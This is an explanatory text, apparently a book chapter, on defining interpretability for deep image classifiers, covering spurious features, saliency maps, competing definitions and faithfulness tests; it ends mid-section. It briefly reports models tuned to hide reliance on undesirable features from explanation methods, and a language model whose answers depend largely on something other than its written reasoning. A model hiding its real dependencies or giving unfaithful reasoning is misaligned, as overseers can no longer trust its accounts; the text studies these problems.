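# Defining interpretability for deep image classifiers

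## How image classifiers work and why accuracy is not enough

An image classifier is a computer program that names what is in a picture, choosing from a fixed list of classes. Medical researchers, for example, train classifiers to grade eye disease from photographs of the retina. Nearly all classifiers today are deep neural networks, programs with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure fits to examples. Interpretability is the study of how people can understand what such systems do. Researchers have never quite agreed on its aim. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, noted that researchers had yet to develop clear concepts of what it would mean for different types of system to be interpretable.

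Rudner and Toner also object to the phrase "black box". Anyone with a copy of a network can print out every weight, and researchers fully understand the mathematical operations. But people can't connect those millions of numbers to things they care about, such as why the network mistook a cat for a dog. This section starts with the arithmetic because it is the easier part.

### From pixels to probabilities

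*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a network small enough to follow step by step. Its input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, for a total of 150,528 numbers. The first layer has 96 filters, which are small grids of weights, here 7 by 7 pixels. Each filter moves across the image two pixels at a time. At each position, the network multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the weights, adds up the products, and replaces a negative sum with zero. The result is an activation, the value that a unit inside the network takes for a given image.

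The network then keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, which leaves 96 grids of 55 by 55, one for each filter. The next four layers apply filters to the grids from the layer below instead of to pixels. After the fifth layer, 9,216 activations remain. The top layers combine all of them, and the last one computes a number for each class, called the class score. Networks built from sliding filters like these are called convolutional networks.

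Class scores can be any size, so a final step called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one. If $S_c$ is the score of class $c$, its probability is

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

where the sum runs over all the classes. Suppose there are only two, sheep and goat, and a photograph gets a score of 5 for sheep and 3 for goat. The probability of sheep is then 88.1%. If the goat score fell to 1, the probability of sheep would climb to 98.2%, although the sheep score had not moved at all. Anyone who wants to know what counts in favour of sheep has to keep the two quantities apart.

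### Training, gradients and learned features

Zeiler and Fergus trained their network on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection that people had sorted into 1,000 classes. During training, the loss for each photograph is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. In the example above, the loss is 0.13 if the animal is a sheep and 2.13 if it is a goat.

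Training uses a gradient to lower the loss. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose very slightly and everything else stayed the same. Back-propagation calculates all these rates in one pass, from the output back towards the input. The program then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss and goes on to the next batch of images. Zeiler and Fergus went through their photographs 70 times, which took about 12 days on one graphics card.

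The same sweep can continue back to the pixels, with the weights held fixed, to compute the slope of a class score with respect to each pixel. These slopes show which pixels would change the score most if they changed slightly. Many explanation methods need these slopes, rather than the slopes for the weights that training needs.

The only labels are "sheep" and "goat", so nobody tells the network which patterns to detect between the image and the label. A learned feature is a pattern that the network came to detect in training. Zeiler and Fergus collected the image patches that produced the strongest activations in each layer, and found corners and edges in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects in the fifth. The best-studied examples are the curves detected by a family of units in InceptionV1, a convolutional network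 from the mid-2010s. *Curve Detectors* points out that no one optimised these units to detect curves; the training objective was only to classify images. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tested the units in several ways. When they rotated an image that activated one curve unit, that unit gradually stopped activating and the unit for the next orientation became active.

Some units respond to more than one pattern. Olah and colleagues also describe a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, which have no visible property in common. Partly for this reason, they define a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted sum of the activations in a layer. For example, 0.6 times one unit's activation plus 0.8 times another's may follow one recognisable pattern even where each unit alone responds to several. There are also far more possible directions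 than units. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, extracted a dictionary of 32,000 directions from a network that has 768 activations for each piece of an image.

Researchers disagree about whether directions are the right place to look. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence on the interpretability of such extracted features as inconclusive. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, has since changed his mind about the cat-and-car unit. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he blames muddled units in InceptionV1 on ordinary faults in its architecture. In networks with the same size and training data but later design improvements, he finds that 99 to 100% of the units in the last layer are easy to interpret. That is a strong result for one line of networks, but he presents the wider claim as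 a working hypothesis. For now, it is safest to say that a learned feature may be represented by a unit or a direction, and to check which.

### The classifiers in use now

Convolutional networks have grown since 2013 and are still in everyday use. *From Pixels to Explanations* (2026), a paper on diabetic eye disease, compares six networks that are common in recent medical imaging. Four are convolutional, including ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and two are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and passes the tokens through layers of attention, in which every token takes in a weighted mixture of the others. Like a convolutional network, it then outputs one score per class.

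Researchers compare classifiers mainly by accuracy, the share of test images for which the top class is the correct one. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, selected 40 ImageNet classifiers from a public library whose results table has 1,556 rows. The reported accuracies of these 40 ranged from 63.1% to 88.9%.

Many teams no longer train a whole classifier. They take a large network that someone else has trained, called a backbone, freeze its weights, and train a small classifying layer on top. Two common backbones are CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and Meta's DINOv3. CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions, and it places pictures and text in a shared space where matching pairs lie close together. DINOv3 learned from images without labels or captions. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet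 for a single linear layer on the frozen network of 7 billion weights, and 89.3% for the best caption-trained backbone tested, a successor to CLIP. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) compares DINOv3 and CLIP at a smaller size under matched conditions, and reports 83.6% for DINOv3 and 79.3% for CLIP.

The added part can be tiny. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), a classifier for chest X-rays has about 2.1 million trainable weights on top of the backbone's 7 billion frozen ones. If the added part is a single linear layer, each class score is a weighted sum of the backbone's final activations, and anyone can read off which activations pushed it up. The difficulty is in working out what those activations respond to. That requires studying the backbone, and the people who trained it may never have had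 sheep and goats in mind.

### What accuracy hides

Suppose a company builds a classifier to tell sheep from goats and tests two candidate networks on 1,000 photographs, 500 of each animal. Because of where the photographer found the animals, 475 of the sheep stand on grass and 475 of the goats stand on rock. The first network labels grass as sheep and rock as goat, so it gets 950 photographs right without having learned anything about the animals. The second uses the shape of the head, confuses some shorn sheep with goats, and gets 930 right. If the company chooses by accuracy alone, it will ship the first network, which will label every sheep on a rocky hill farm a goat.

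Grass is a spurious feature here because it appears with the class in the data but does not define it. The test could not expose the problem because the same photographer took the training and test photographs. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain more generally that accuracy stays high because validation and test images often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data. The usual checks therefore overestimate how well a model will do elsewhere. Real cases are common, and some are medical.

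*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the mechanism in a controlled experiment. The researchers assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG compression settings, then made versions of the training set that varied in how often an image's setting matched its class. They trained a standard convolutional network on each version. As the match grew tighter, accuracy rose on test images with the same compression pattern. On the original test images, weak matches did no noticeable harm, but strong ones lowered accuracy. Strong matches could therefore make the network look better or worse depending on the test set, because of a cue that people can hardly see.

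Li tested the effect of visible changes in background by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto eight kinds of background, and onto flat grey for comparison. Averaged over 20 classifiers, accuracy on aeroplanes was 51 percentage points lower against buildings than against grey, but only 4 points lower against clouds. Accuracy on dogs fell by about 2 points at most on any background. An aeroplane pasted onto a building is an unusual picture, but a single overall accuracy figure would still hide the difference between aeroplanes and dogs.

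Harder tests help, and Li's is a good one, but somebody has to suspect that the background matters before building a test that varies it. Suspecting JPEG settings was fairly unusual. People therefore also need a way to find out what the network uses, so that they know which features to test.

### Two questions and two methods from 2013

Suppose a classifier labels a hill farmer's photograph of a sheep "goat". The farmer wants to know why the network gave that output for that photograph, and the answer might be "the rock in the lower half". A buyer deciding whether to install the classifier wants to know what it uses to identify goats in general, across many images, including ones that nobody has taken yet. Delzer and Bender similarly distinguish local methods, which explain individual decisions, from global methods, which characterise the model at a more general level.

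Zeiler and Fergus had both kinds of evidence, though they did not make this distinction. They slid a grey square over a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball and recorded the output at each position. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball was still in view, the top class became "tennis ball". This result is about one picture. They also looked at a set of units in the fifth layer across nine pictures that seemed to have little in common, and found that the grass in the background activated the units. This is evidence about the network beyond any single picture, but not yet about a class, since a network can detect grass without any class score depending on it.

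Interest in such questions picked up in 2012, when a convolutional network won the ImageNet competition with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. Nobody could explain in any detail why it worked so well. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied two methods to a single network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Both methods use the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels.

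The first method starts from a blank image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the score of a chosen class, while the weights stay fixed. The result is an artificial picture of what the network scores highly as a goose, for example. Simonyan and colleagues used the class score because the probability can also rise when the other classes' scores fall, and the pictures were less clear when they tried using the probability. They took the idea of searching for an input that strongly activates a unit from 2009 work by Erhan and colleagues. The second method starts from a real photograph and computes the gradient of the score once. It produces a map in which the brightest pixels are those where a small change would affect the score most. Years later, Rudner and Toner observed from the published maps that the network used the dog itself to identify a dog but relied partly on the ocean to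 identify a sailboat.

Simonyan and colleagues explained the difference between the two results only briefly, at the end of a technical comparison with Zeiler and Fergus's method. They wrote that the artificial picture shows the network's memorised notion of a class and "is not specific to any particular image", whereas the map is specific to one image.

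## Stating the definition

The farmer and the buyer both want an explanation. Researchers have spent about a decade trying to define what makes one good, and each of the main definitions covers part of what the farmer and the buyer need.

### The published definitions

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) start from a dictionary definition and call a system interpretable if someone can explain or present it "in understandable terms to a human". This definition refers to the audience and the terms of the explanation, but it doesn't specify which human or what about the system needs explaining, and it doesn't require the explanation to be true. Later, the paper lists ways in which tasks may differ. A person may want general patterns, such as the key features governing galaxy formation, or the reasons for one decision, such as a rejected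 loan. People may also differ in expertise and available time. Someone making a decision at a hospital bedside has far less time to read an explanation than someone doing a scientific study. The paper offers these differences as hypotheses and doesn't include them in the definition.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, instead defined interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a ...", crediting Biran and Cotton. This definition makes interpretability a matter of degree and excludes appealing explanations that miss the cause. It is limited by the word "decision", since Miller's review deals mainly with everyday explanations of particular events rather than general relationships. The definition therefore suits the farmer with one mislabelled sheep, but not the buyer, whose question is about goats in general.

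Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), as summarised in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025), consider a method interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. Anyone can test this by showing people images and recording their guesses of the method's output. But people can guess right for the wrong reason. A farmer who has never seen an explanation and simply names the animal would match the grass-and-rock network on the 950 of 1,000 test photographs that it got right, and so predict its output 95% of the time without understanding it.

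*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) defines two terms, interpretation and explanation, where others use one. An interpretation maps an abstract concept, such as a predicted class, into a domain that people can make sense of. An explanation is the collection of features in that domain that contributed to a decision on a given example. An artificial picture that the network scores highly as a goose is therefore an interpretation, while a heat map that colours each pixel or region by its share in a prediction is an explanation. The standard for "make sense of" is low, though, because arrays of pixels meet it if a person can look at them, even with no idea what the picture shows.

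Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, are the most explicit about truth and audience. They define interpretable machine learning as using models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in the data. Knowledge is "relevant" if it gives a particular audience insight into a problem of theirs. For example, they note that a doctor diagnosing one patient wants different information from an engineer checking whether an image classifier discriminates by race. They therefore divide post hoc explanations, which people extract from a model after training, into prediction-level and dataset-level interpretation.

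They also distinguish predictive accuracy, which is how well the model fits the data, from descriptive accuracy, which is how well an interpretation captures what the model learned. If a classifier labels grass as sheep, an interpretation that reveals this has excellent descriptive accuracy, although it is useless as knowledge about sheep. Descriptive accuracy matters more to someone deciding whether to install a classifier, because they need to know its faults.

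### Putting the pieces together

The working definition below combines these proposals and narrows them to deep image classifiers. It does not appear in this form in any of them.

> A classifier is interpretable to a given audience to the degree that its behaviour can be explained faithfully in terms that audience understands. This includes both why it gave a particular output for one image and which features it relies on for a class.

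The definition has four parts. *Explained behaviour* means that the account describes what the network does and is faithful, that is, true of the model and not merely plausible to a person. *Understandable terms* means that the audience can follow the words or pictures in the account. *Single predictions* covers the farmer's question, and *class features* covers the buyer's.

Anyone who wants to apply the definition to a real classifier has six slots to fill.

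| Slot | What a claim has to state | Filled in for the sheep and goats |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which trained network | The network that learned grass and rock |
| Behaviour | Which output needs explaining | The class score for goat |
| Audience | Who has to understand | Farmers with no training in machine learning |
| Vocabulary | Which terms they already use | Horns, fleece, grass, rock |
| Scope | One image, a class, or both | This photograph, and goats in general |
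| Faithfulness | How someone checked the account against the model | Swapping rock for grass and measuring the score |

The sentence "ResNet-50 is interpretable" fills none of these slots properly. It doesn't even identify a specific model, because ResNet-50 is an architecture. Different teams train it on different images, and two trained copies can rely on different features.

The behaviour in the definition is easy to specify too loosely. The class score and the probability, for instance, may need different explanations. According to Miller, people who ask why something happened usually mean why it happened *rather than* something else, so an explanation that leaves out the alternative may not answer their question. In Miller's example of a program that labels pictures of arthropods, the animal's six legs explain why the program chose "beetle" instead of "spider", but not why it chose "beetle"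 over another insect with six legs.

The phrase "to the degree that" makes interpretability a matter of degree, but the definition won't always rank one classifier above another. One classifier may come with good accounts of single predictions and poor accounts of its classes, and another the reverse, and the definition gives no way to weigh the two kinds of account against each other. A single number would hide this difference, just as overall accuracy hid the difference between aeroplanes and dogs.

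### Four explanations that fall short

Suppose the company answers the farmer by printing out every weight in the network. The printout is perfectly faithful because it is the model, but it fails a strict standard that Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls simulatability. This standard requires that a person be able to take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the first layer alone applies 96 filters of 147 weights each at roughly 12,000 positions, or about 170 million multiplications for one photograph. At one per second, day and night, this would take more than five years. The farmer would then have 96 grids of numbers, none labelled with a word such as "rock".

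The printout isn't in understandable terms, so it gives neither the farmer nor the buyer an answer. Size is the main obstacle here, more than the type of model. Lipton notes that a deep decision tree or a linear model with very many inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Now suppose the company uses a second model to write a caption from the photograph and the network's incorrect label, "goat". The caption is fluent and describes the animal as having curved horns and a short coat. The farmer understands every word, but the caption fails on explained behaviour because it would read the same if the company swapped the grass-and-rock network for any other network that also answered "goat". Miller, again following Biran and Cotton, calls this kind of text a justification, which explains why a decision is good without necessarily describing how the system reached it.

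Text from the same model is not automatically safer. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) repeatedly prompted the language model Qwen2.5 to give an answer together with its reasoning. They used gradients to measure how far the answer depended on anything other than the written reasoning. On a scale from 0 (nothing else) to 1, the scores were consistently above 0.8. The test used only text and measured only the effect of small changes. Still, if a model's answer can depend this much on something other than its written reasoning, a caption from a separate model deserves no trust until someone has checked it against the classifier.

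A heat map does better. If it highlights the lower half of the photograph and has passed a test of faithfulness, the farmer learns that the network responded to something there. It doesn't identify class features, because one photograph can't show whether the network relies on the same thing for other goats. Its terms are also imprecise, since it shows where the network responded but not what it responded to. In the lower half, that could be the rock, the colour grey, a rough texture or the animal's feet.

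A class prototype is an artificial picture that the network scores very highly for a class. A prototype of "goat" full of horns and boulders gives the buyer a clue about the class. It doesn't show the farmer whether the horns or the boulders decided the classification of this photograph, so it fails to explain single predictions. Even for the buyer, a prototype may be incomplete or misleading. Montavon and colleagues warn that a class may take several quite different forms, which no single prototype can fully represent. Researchers make prototypes look natural by adding a second model of what real pictures look like. Montavon and colleagues warn that if this model dominates, the prototype hides the classifier's failures, for example by showing a realistic goat without the boulders.

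### Objections to the words

Lipton's paper is the best-known criticism of definitions of this kind. Lipton observes that many papers call models interpretable without defining the term. He argues that either everyone agrees on its meaning but nobody has written it down, or the term is ill-defined and claims that models are interpretable have a "quasi-scientific character". He concludes from the literature that interpretability "is not a monolithic concept".

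Lipton sorts the meanings of interpretability into two families. Transparency concerns how the model works: whether a person can simulate the whole of it, whether each part has an intuitive meaning, and whether the training algorithm behaves predictably. Post hoc explanation concerns what else people can learn from the model once it is trained. Something can be interpretable post hoc without being transparent. People, for example, explain their decisions even though nobody can trace those decisions through their neurons.

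Usage hasn't settled since. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, use "interpretability" for a model's structure and "explainability" for its connection to scientific knowledge. On their account, a researcher who inspects a convolutional layer's filters may interpret the network without explaining it, if the patterns match nothing in physics. Miller treats the two words as synonyms. Montavon and colleagues use one of their two words for the class and the other for a single decision.

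Lipton is right that the word has several meanings. The working definition adopts one and leaves out some of the others. It values a transparent structure only when that structure helps someone produce a faithful account. It doesn't cover whether training will converge on a unique solution, which Lipton includes under transparency, so an engineer who needs a guarantee about retraining would have to ask for it under another name. In exchange, a claim with all six slots filled can turn out to be false, which answers the charge that such claims are quasi-scientific.

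The other weak word is "explain". Doshi-Velez and Kim concede that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive", so a definition of interpretability that relies on the word may be just as unclear. Miller defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question that refers to causes, which works for single predictions. But "Which features does the network rely on for goats?" is a different sort of question because it isn't about an event.

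Miller's own scheme suggests how to handle it. Alongside why-questions, Miller places how-questions and what-if questions, which people answer by imagining a change and asking whether the event would still happen. A claim about reliance fits this pattern. Saying that the network relies on rock for "goat" means that removing rock would lower the goat score across many images. Both halves of the definition are then claims about what would happen if something were different, which people can test by experiment. Choosing the right changes is difficult, and most disputes about faithfulness begin there, but the word "explain" is clear enough to work with.

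### Inference equivariance

*Foundations of Interpretable Models*, by Barbiero and colleagues, raises the more practical objection that existing definitions are not "actionable". An engineer who reads that a model should be understandable to a human still doesn't know how to build one. The working definition is open to the same objection, since it describes what an explanation has to achieve but does not specify an architecture.

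Their replacement is inference equivariance. Let $m$ be the model, $h$ the person's own way of reasoning, and $\tau$ a translation from the model's variables into the person's terms. The model is interpretable to that person if

$$\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x))$$

for every input $x$. In their example, a model receives two unnamed features of a picture of a digit and outputs 1 or 0. The translation reads the features as "is a one" and "is red", and the output as "is even". Given a zero that isn't red, the features are 0 and 0, and the model outputs 1, which translates to "even". The person can also take the other route: translate the features first, learn that the picture is neither a one nor red, and conclude "even" without the model. If both routes agree for every input, the person's reasoning matches the model's behaviour.

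This is a stricter form of Kim, Khanna and Koyejo's idea. The farmer who names the animal satisfies the equation on 950 photographs and breaks it on the 50 with unusual backgrounds. Barbiero and colleagues would call the network partially interpretable to that farmer. Requiring the equation to hold for *every* input exposes the wrong reasoning, but it also makes the test impractical. A picture of ten by ten black or white pixels has $2^{100}$ possible versions, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. That is far below the usual estimate of around $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe, although the paper describes it as more. The number of versions of a 17 by 17 picture would exceed that estimate. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the number of possible inputs has more than 362,000 digits.

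An engineer can instead aim to build a model that compresses the image into a small set of concepts, meaning properties that people can recognise and name, while keeping everything the model needs for its answer. If the output depends only on ten yes-or-no concepts, the table has 1,024 rows, and checking one row covers every image that shares those ten values.

It also adds a new way to fail. Suppose the translation swaps the names, so that the model's variable for zeros becomes "one" and its variable for ones becomes "zero". The two routes can still always give the same answers, even though the person is wrong about what each variable means. Barbiero and colleagues say that fixing this requires extra information to align the model's concepts with the person's, such as a probe that matches each variable to the right name.

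By January 2026 the proposal had changed. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) conceded that a user's ability to predict the output is essential but not enough. They kept inference equivariance and added three conditions: the model discards irrelevant detail, its concepts mean what the user means by them, and the user can reason about its structure. They illustrate the last condition with a model that tends to answer yes when exactly one of two features is present. A student who can think only in weighted sums can't reproduce this rule, because each feature counts for yes when it appears alone and for no when the other is present. A researcher who can think in terms of combinations can reproduce it, so the model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

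They use this to answer the claim in Kevin Murphy's 2023 machine learning textbook that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability exists or ever will. By their account, Murphy is pessimistic because interpretability depends on the user and the task. They reply by including the user as a variable in the mathematics. The working definition does the same in words with "for a given audience", and it works only for that reason. With either version, someone still has to find out what a particular farmer understands.

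### The Standard Interpretable Model

The most developed version of this programme is the Standard Interpretable Model, which is a theory, not a network. Barbiero and colleagues begin with a person who has a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited time to think, and set three premises for such a person.

- **Concept alignment:** if a change makes an object rounder in the person's judgement, the model's value for "round" must go up as well.
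- **Concept-prediction dependency:** if a change leaves every shared concept as it was, the output must stay the same. A model that recognises an apple because it is small and round shouldn't change its answer when someone changes the background.
- **Hypothesis space alignment:** the model may combine concepts only in ways the person can follow. A rule with a thousand conditions is out, even if each condition is clear.

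Each premise comes with a measurement. For the dependency premise, take the gradient of every concept with respect to the input. Together these gradients span a set of directions. If the gradient of the class score lies within that set, no small change to the image can move the score without moving some concept. For one class score, the violation is

$$1 - \lVert Q_c^\top q \rVert^2$$

where $q$ is the gradient of the score scaled to length one, and the columns of $Q_c$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the concept directions. The result is 0 if the concepts account for everything and 1 if they account for nothing. At an angle of 30 degrees to the concept directions it is 0.25, and at 60 degrees it is 0.75. This is the measurement behind the Qwen2.5 result above.

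To test concept alignment, they took an image of a handwritten digit and made a series of copies, each redder than the last. They then asked three models that handle both pictures and text to rank the copies by redness. For CLIP, they compared each image with the word "red" in the model's shared space for images and text. For Moondream2 and Qwen2, they showed two images side by side, asked which was redder, and took the majority of three answers. The models' rankings differed from one another in most cases and were far from the true order. Moondream2 and Qwen2 sometimes changed their answer when the same two images swapped places.

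Researchers often use models like these to label concepts in large image collections, so this is a fairly alarming result for a word as simple as "red". However, the team was able to recover the order perfectly without retraining the model. They made a set of reference images in a known order of redness and matched each test image to the nearest reference by its activations in Moondream2's image encoder. The encoder therefore held the information, and the model probably lost it when turning it into an answer.

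For image classifiers, the theory would add a definite check for hidden influences. If the vocabulary were "horns" and "fleece", changing the background behind a goat would show that the network that learned grass and rock fails the dependency premise. If "grass" and "rock" were added to the vocabulary, the same network could meet all three premises. It would then be fully interpretable but still useless on a rocky hill farm. It would also be interpretable under the working definition, and rightly so, because interpretability lets the buyer see the fault but leaves the buyer to act on it.

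Adopting the theory as the definition would lose the distinction between a well-studied network and an unexamined one. In the theory's comparison of methods, LIME (which fits a simple model around one prediction) and sparse autoencoders (which rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary) meet none of the three premises. TCAV, which measures how a class score responds to a named concept, earns only partial credit, for concept alignment. All three fall short because they study a finished network without restricting the information it can use. Nearly every image classifier in use fails by this standard, and careful study afterwards can't change that. The working definition keeps the distinction because it gives credit for what people manage to explain.

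A network that computes named concepts and then classifies from those alone can also be less accurate, because the concepts may hold less information about the label than the image does and can't hold more. Barbiero and colleagues add a second component, called a residual, that uses whatever the concepts miss. They train it so that it can't disturb the part that uses concepts. On small language models this closed most of the accuracy gap with an ordinary model, and they conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of design.

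This is a promising result for models built to be interpretable, but the conclusion is too strong. A residual can change the output while every concept stays the same, which violates the dependency premise. A person can switch the residual off and inspect the rest, but the model makes its accurate predictions with the residual on.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) raises two objections to the January proposal to define interpretability through symmetries. The first is that it is unclear how a broken symmetry leads to a concrete failure of an existing method. The tests on redness and written reasoning partly supply this link. The second is a streetlight effect, in which researchers who look only for structure that fits human terms may miss other structure that affects the output.

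The classifiers that learned JPEG compression settings are a good test of this worry. Nobody would have put "compression setting" in a list of concepts for recognising animals. The dependency measurement could still have detected a problem, because the output would change while every listed concept stayed the same. But it would only have shown that the list was incomplete. A person would still have had to identify the missing concept and give it a name that the audience understands.

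## What it means to explain behaviour

The *explained behaviour* part of the working definition requires an account that is true of the network. People have to settle what an account is about before they can check whether it is true. They often confuse what a network does with how it does it, and they also confuse facts about the network with facts about the things shown in its photographs.

### Behaviour and mechanism

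A classifier's behaviour is the mapping from images to class scores. Its mechanism is the series of internal steps that computes those scores. Two networks can give the same answer for every photograph in a test set and still compute their answers differently. Montavon and colleagues limit their methods to behaviour, seeking a "functional understanding" of a model without explaining its inner workings. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) similarly distinguish what a network has learned to do from how it does it, and concentrate on the "what".

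They define an explanation as a rule that predicts the network's response to certain images, and its faithfulness depends on how often the prediction is wrong. For the network that learned grass and rock, the rule "it answers goat when the animal is a goat" fails on 50 of the 1,000 test photographs. The rule "it answers goat when the animal stands on rock" never fails, so it is more faithful, and it is just as easy to understand. The failure rate also depends on the choice of images. On photographs from a rocky hill farm with only sheep, the first rule would fail every time.

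Mechanistic interpretability, the field that includes Olah and colleagues' work on curve units, tries to reverse-engineer networks into steps that people can follow. Its researchers think that explaining behaviour alone is not enough. A rule that holds for every photograph tested may fail on the next one, and someone who knows the internal steps is more likely to predict the failure. A model's makers can also exploit the fact that tests cover only some inputs. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) cites earlier work in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its dependence on undesirable features. The model still used those features on realistic inputs, but explanation methods that probe a model with unrealistic ones could miss this.

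The usual reply is that a mechanism matters because of its effect on the output. To find out whether Zeiler and Fergus's grass-detecting units affect a class score, someone has to change the units' activations and see whether the score changes, which is a test of behaviour. Someone can also know a mechanism completely and still misunderstand the model, as the next example shows with a two-weight model. Mechanism may be the best evidence of how a model behaves on untested images, but the working definition treats it only as evidence about behaviour and doesn't require it separately.

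### The model and the world

Neuroscientists often train classifiers on brain recordings and then read the weights to find out which parts of the brain are involved in a task. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed how this can go wrong. In their simplest example, one channel records a signal of interest plus a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and another channel records only the disturbance:

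$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The best classifier computes $x_1 - x_2$, which recovers the signal $s$ exactly. Its weights of 1 and −1 make both channels look equally important, but $x_2$ contains no information about $s$. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) points out that lighting can play the same part in photographs. Suppose $x_1$ is the brightness of an animal's coat and $x_2$ is the brightness of a grey wall behind it. Sheep have paler coats, so $s$ is 1 for a sheep and −1 for a goat, and daylight adds the same amount $d$ to coat and wall. A goat's coat then measures 2 in strong light ($d = 3$), while a sheep's coat measures only 1 in weak light ($d = 0$). The coat's brightness alone would mislead the network here, but subtracting the wall's brightness gives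 1 for every sheep and −1 for every goat.

Whether the network relies on the wall depends on what "rely" means. If someone edits the image to make only the wall brighter by 1, the output falls by 1, so in that sense the network does rely on it. If the sun comes out, the coat and wall brighten together and the output stays the same. The wall is also equally bright behind goats and sheep, so its brightness alone doesn't help tell them apart.

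| | Coat ($x_1$) | Wall ($x_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output when someone brightens it alone by 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Covariance with the output across many photographs | 1 | 0 |
| Use for telling sheep from goats on its own | Some | None |

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Haufe and colleagues proposed using it in 2013 to avoid overinterpreting the weights of linear models.

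Statisticians call a feature like the wall a suppressor, and it can even get the larger weight. In another of the 2013 examples, the informative channel alone had a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the uninformative one 0.04, but the best combination reached 0.92 by giving the uninformative channel twice the weight. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) extended the argument to deep networks in *Learning how to explain neural networks*. They point out that the weights show how to extract the signal, not what it is, because the weights have to change whenever the disturbance does. In VGG16, a convolutional network, they found that directions estimated from the data captured more of the information in a unit's input than the unit's own weights did.

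People disagree about whether an explanation should credit a feature that has no statistical association with the class. By 2024, Haufe and colleagues were arguing that it should not, and that most popular methods fail this standard because they credit such features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right standard depends on the use. It compares two versions of Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features. One sets a feature's value and breaks its link with the other features. The other treats the value as an observation and so also takes into account whatever usually goes with it.

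In a model of mortality, the observing version assigned importance to body mass index, which the model did not use. It was also the worse guide for loan applicants who wanted to lower the risk that a bank's model predicted for them. But when Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the observing version found more of the right genes. This is more useful to a biologist, who wants to learn about the genes and doesn't need an explanation that is faithful to one particular model.

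Under the working definition, an explanation must be true to the classifier, so it has to include the wall. Saying only that coat and wall are "equally important" would be a bad explanation, because a farmer would probably take it to mean that sheep and goats stand in front of different walls. A better explanation would state that a brighter wall lowers the sheep score if the coat stays the same, and that the network uses the wall to correct for daylight. Explaining the wall's role requires data as well as weights, because if coat and wall varied independently, the same two weights would mean that the network was combining two separate pieces of evidence.

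The role also affects what the buyer should do. The wall correction, unlike the reliance on rock, works on any farm where the same daylight falls on animal and wall, and removing it would make the classifier worse. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) observe in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that explanation methods do not distinguish between these cases.

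### Deleting the features

The most common test of faithfulness is to delete the features that an explanation marks as important. Given a heat map, a researcher removes pixels in batches, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the network's output after each batch until no pixels are left. If the map is faithful, the output should drop early. An insertion test starts from an empty image and puts the highest-ranked pixels back first, so the output should rise early. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two tests by subtracting the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve.

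Deleting the region that a saliency map highlights can show that the map is wrong. One method that Fong and Vedaldi examined highlighted the back bumper of a truck. When they removed that area, the network's probability for "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850, so the network could recognise the truck without the bumper.

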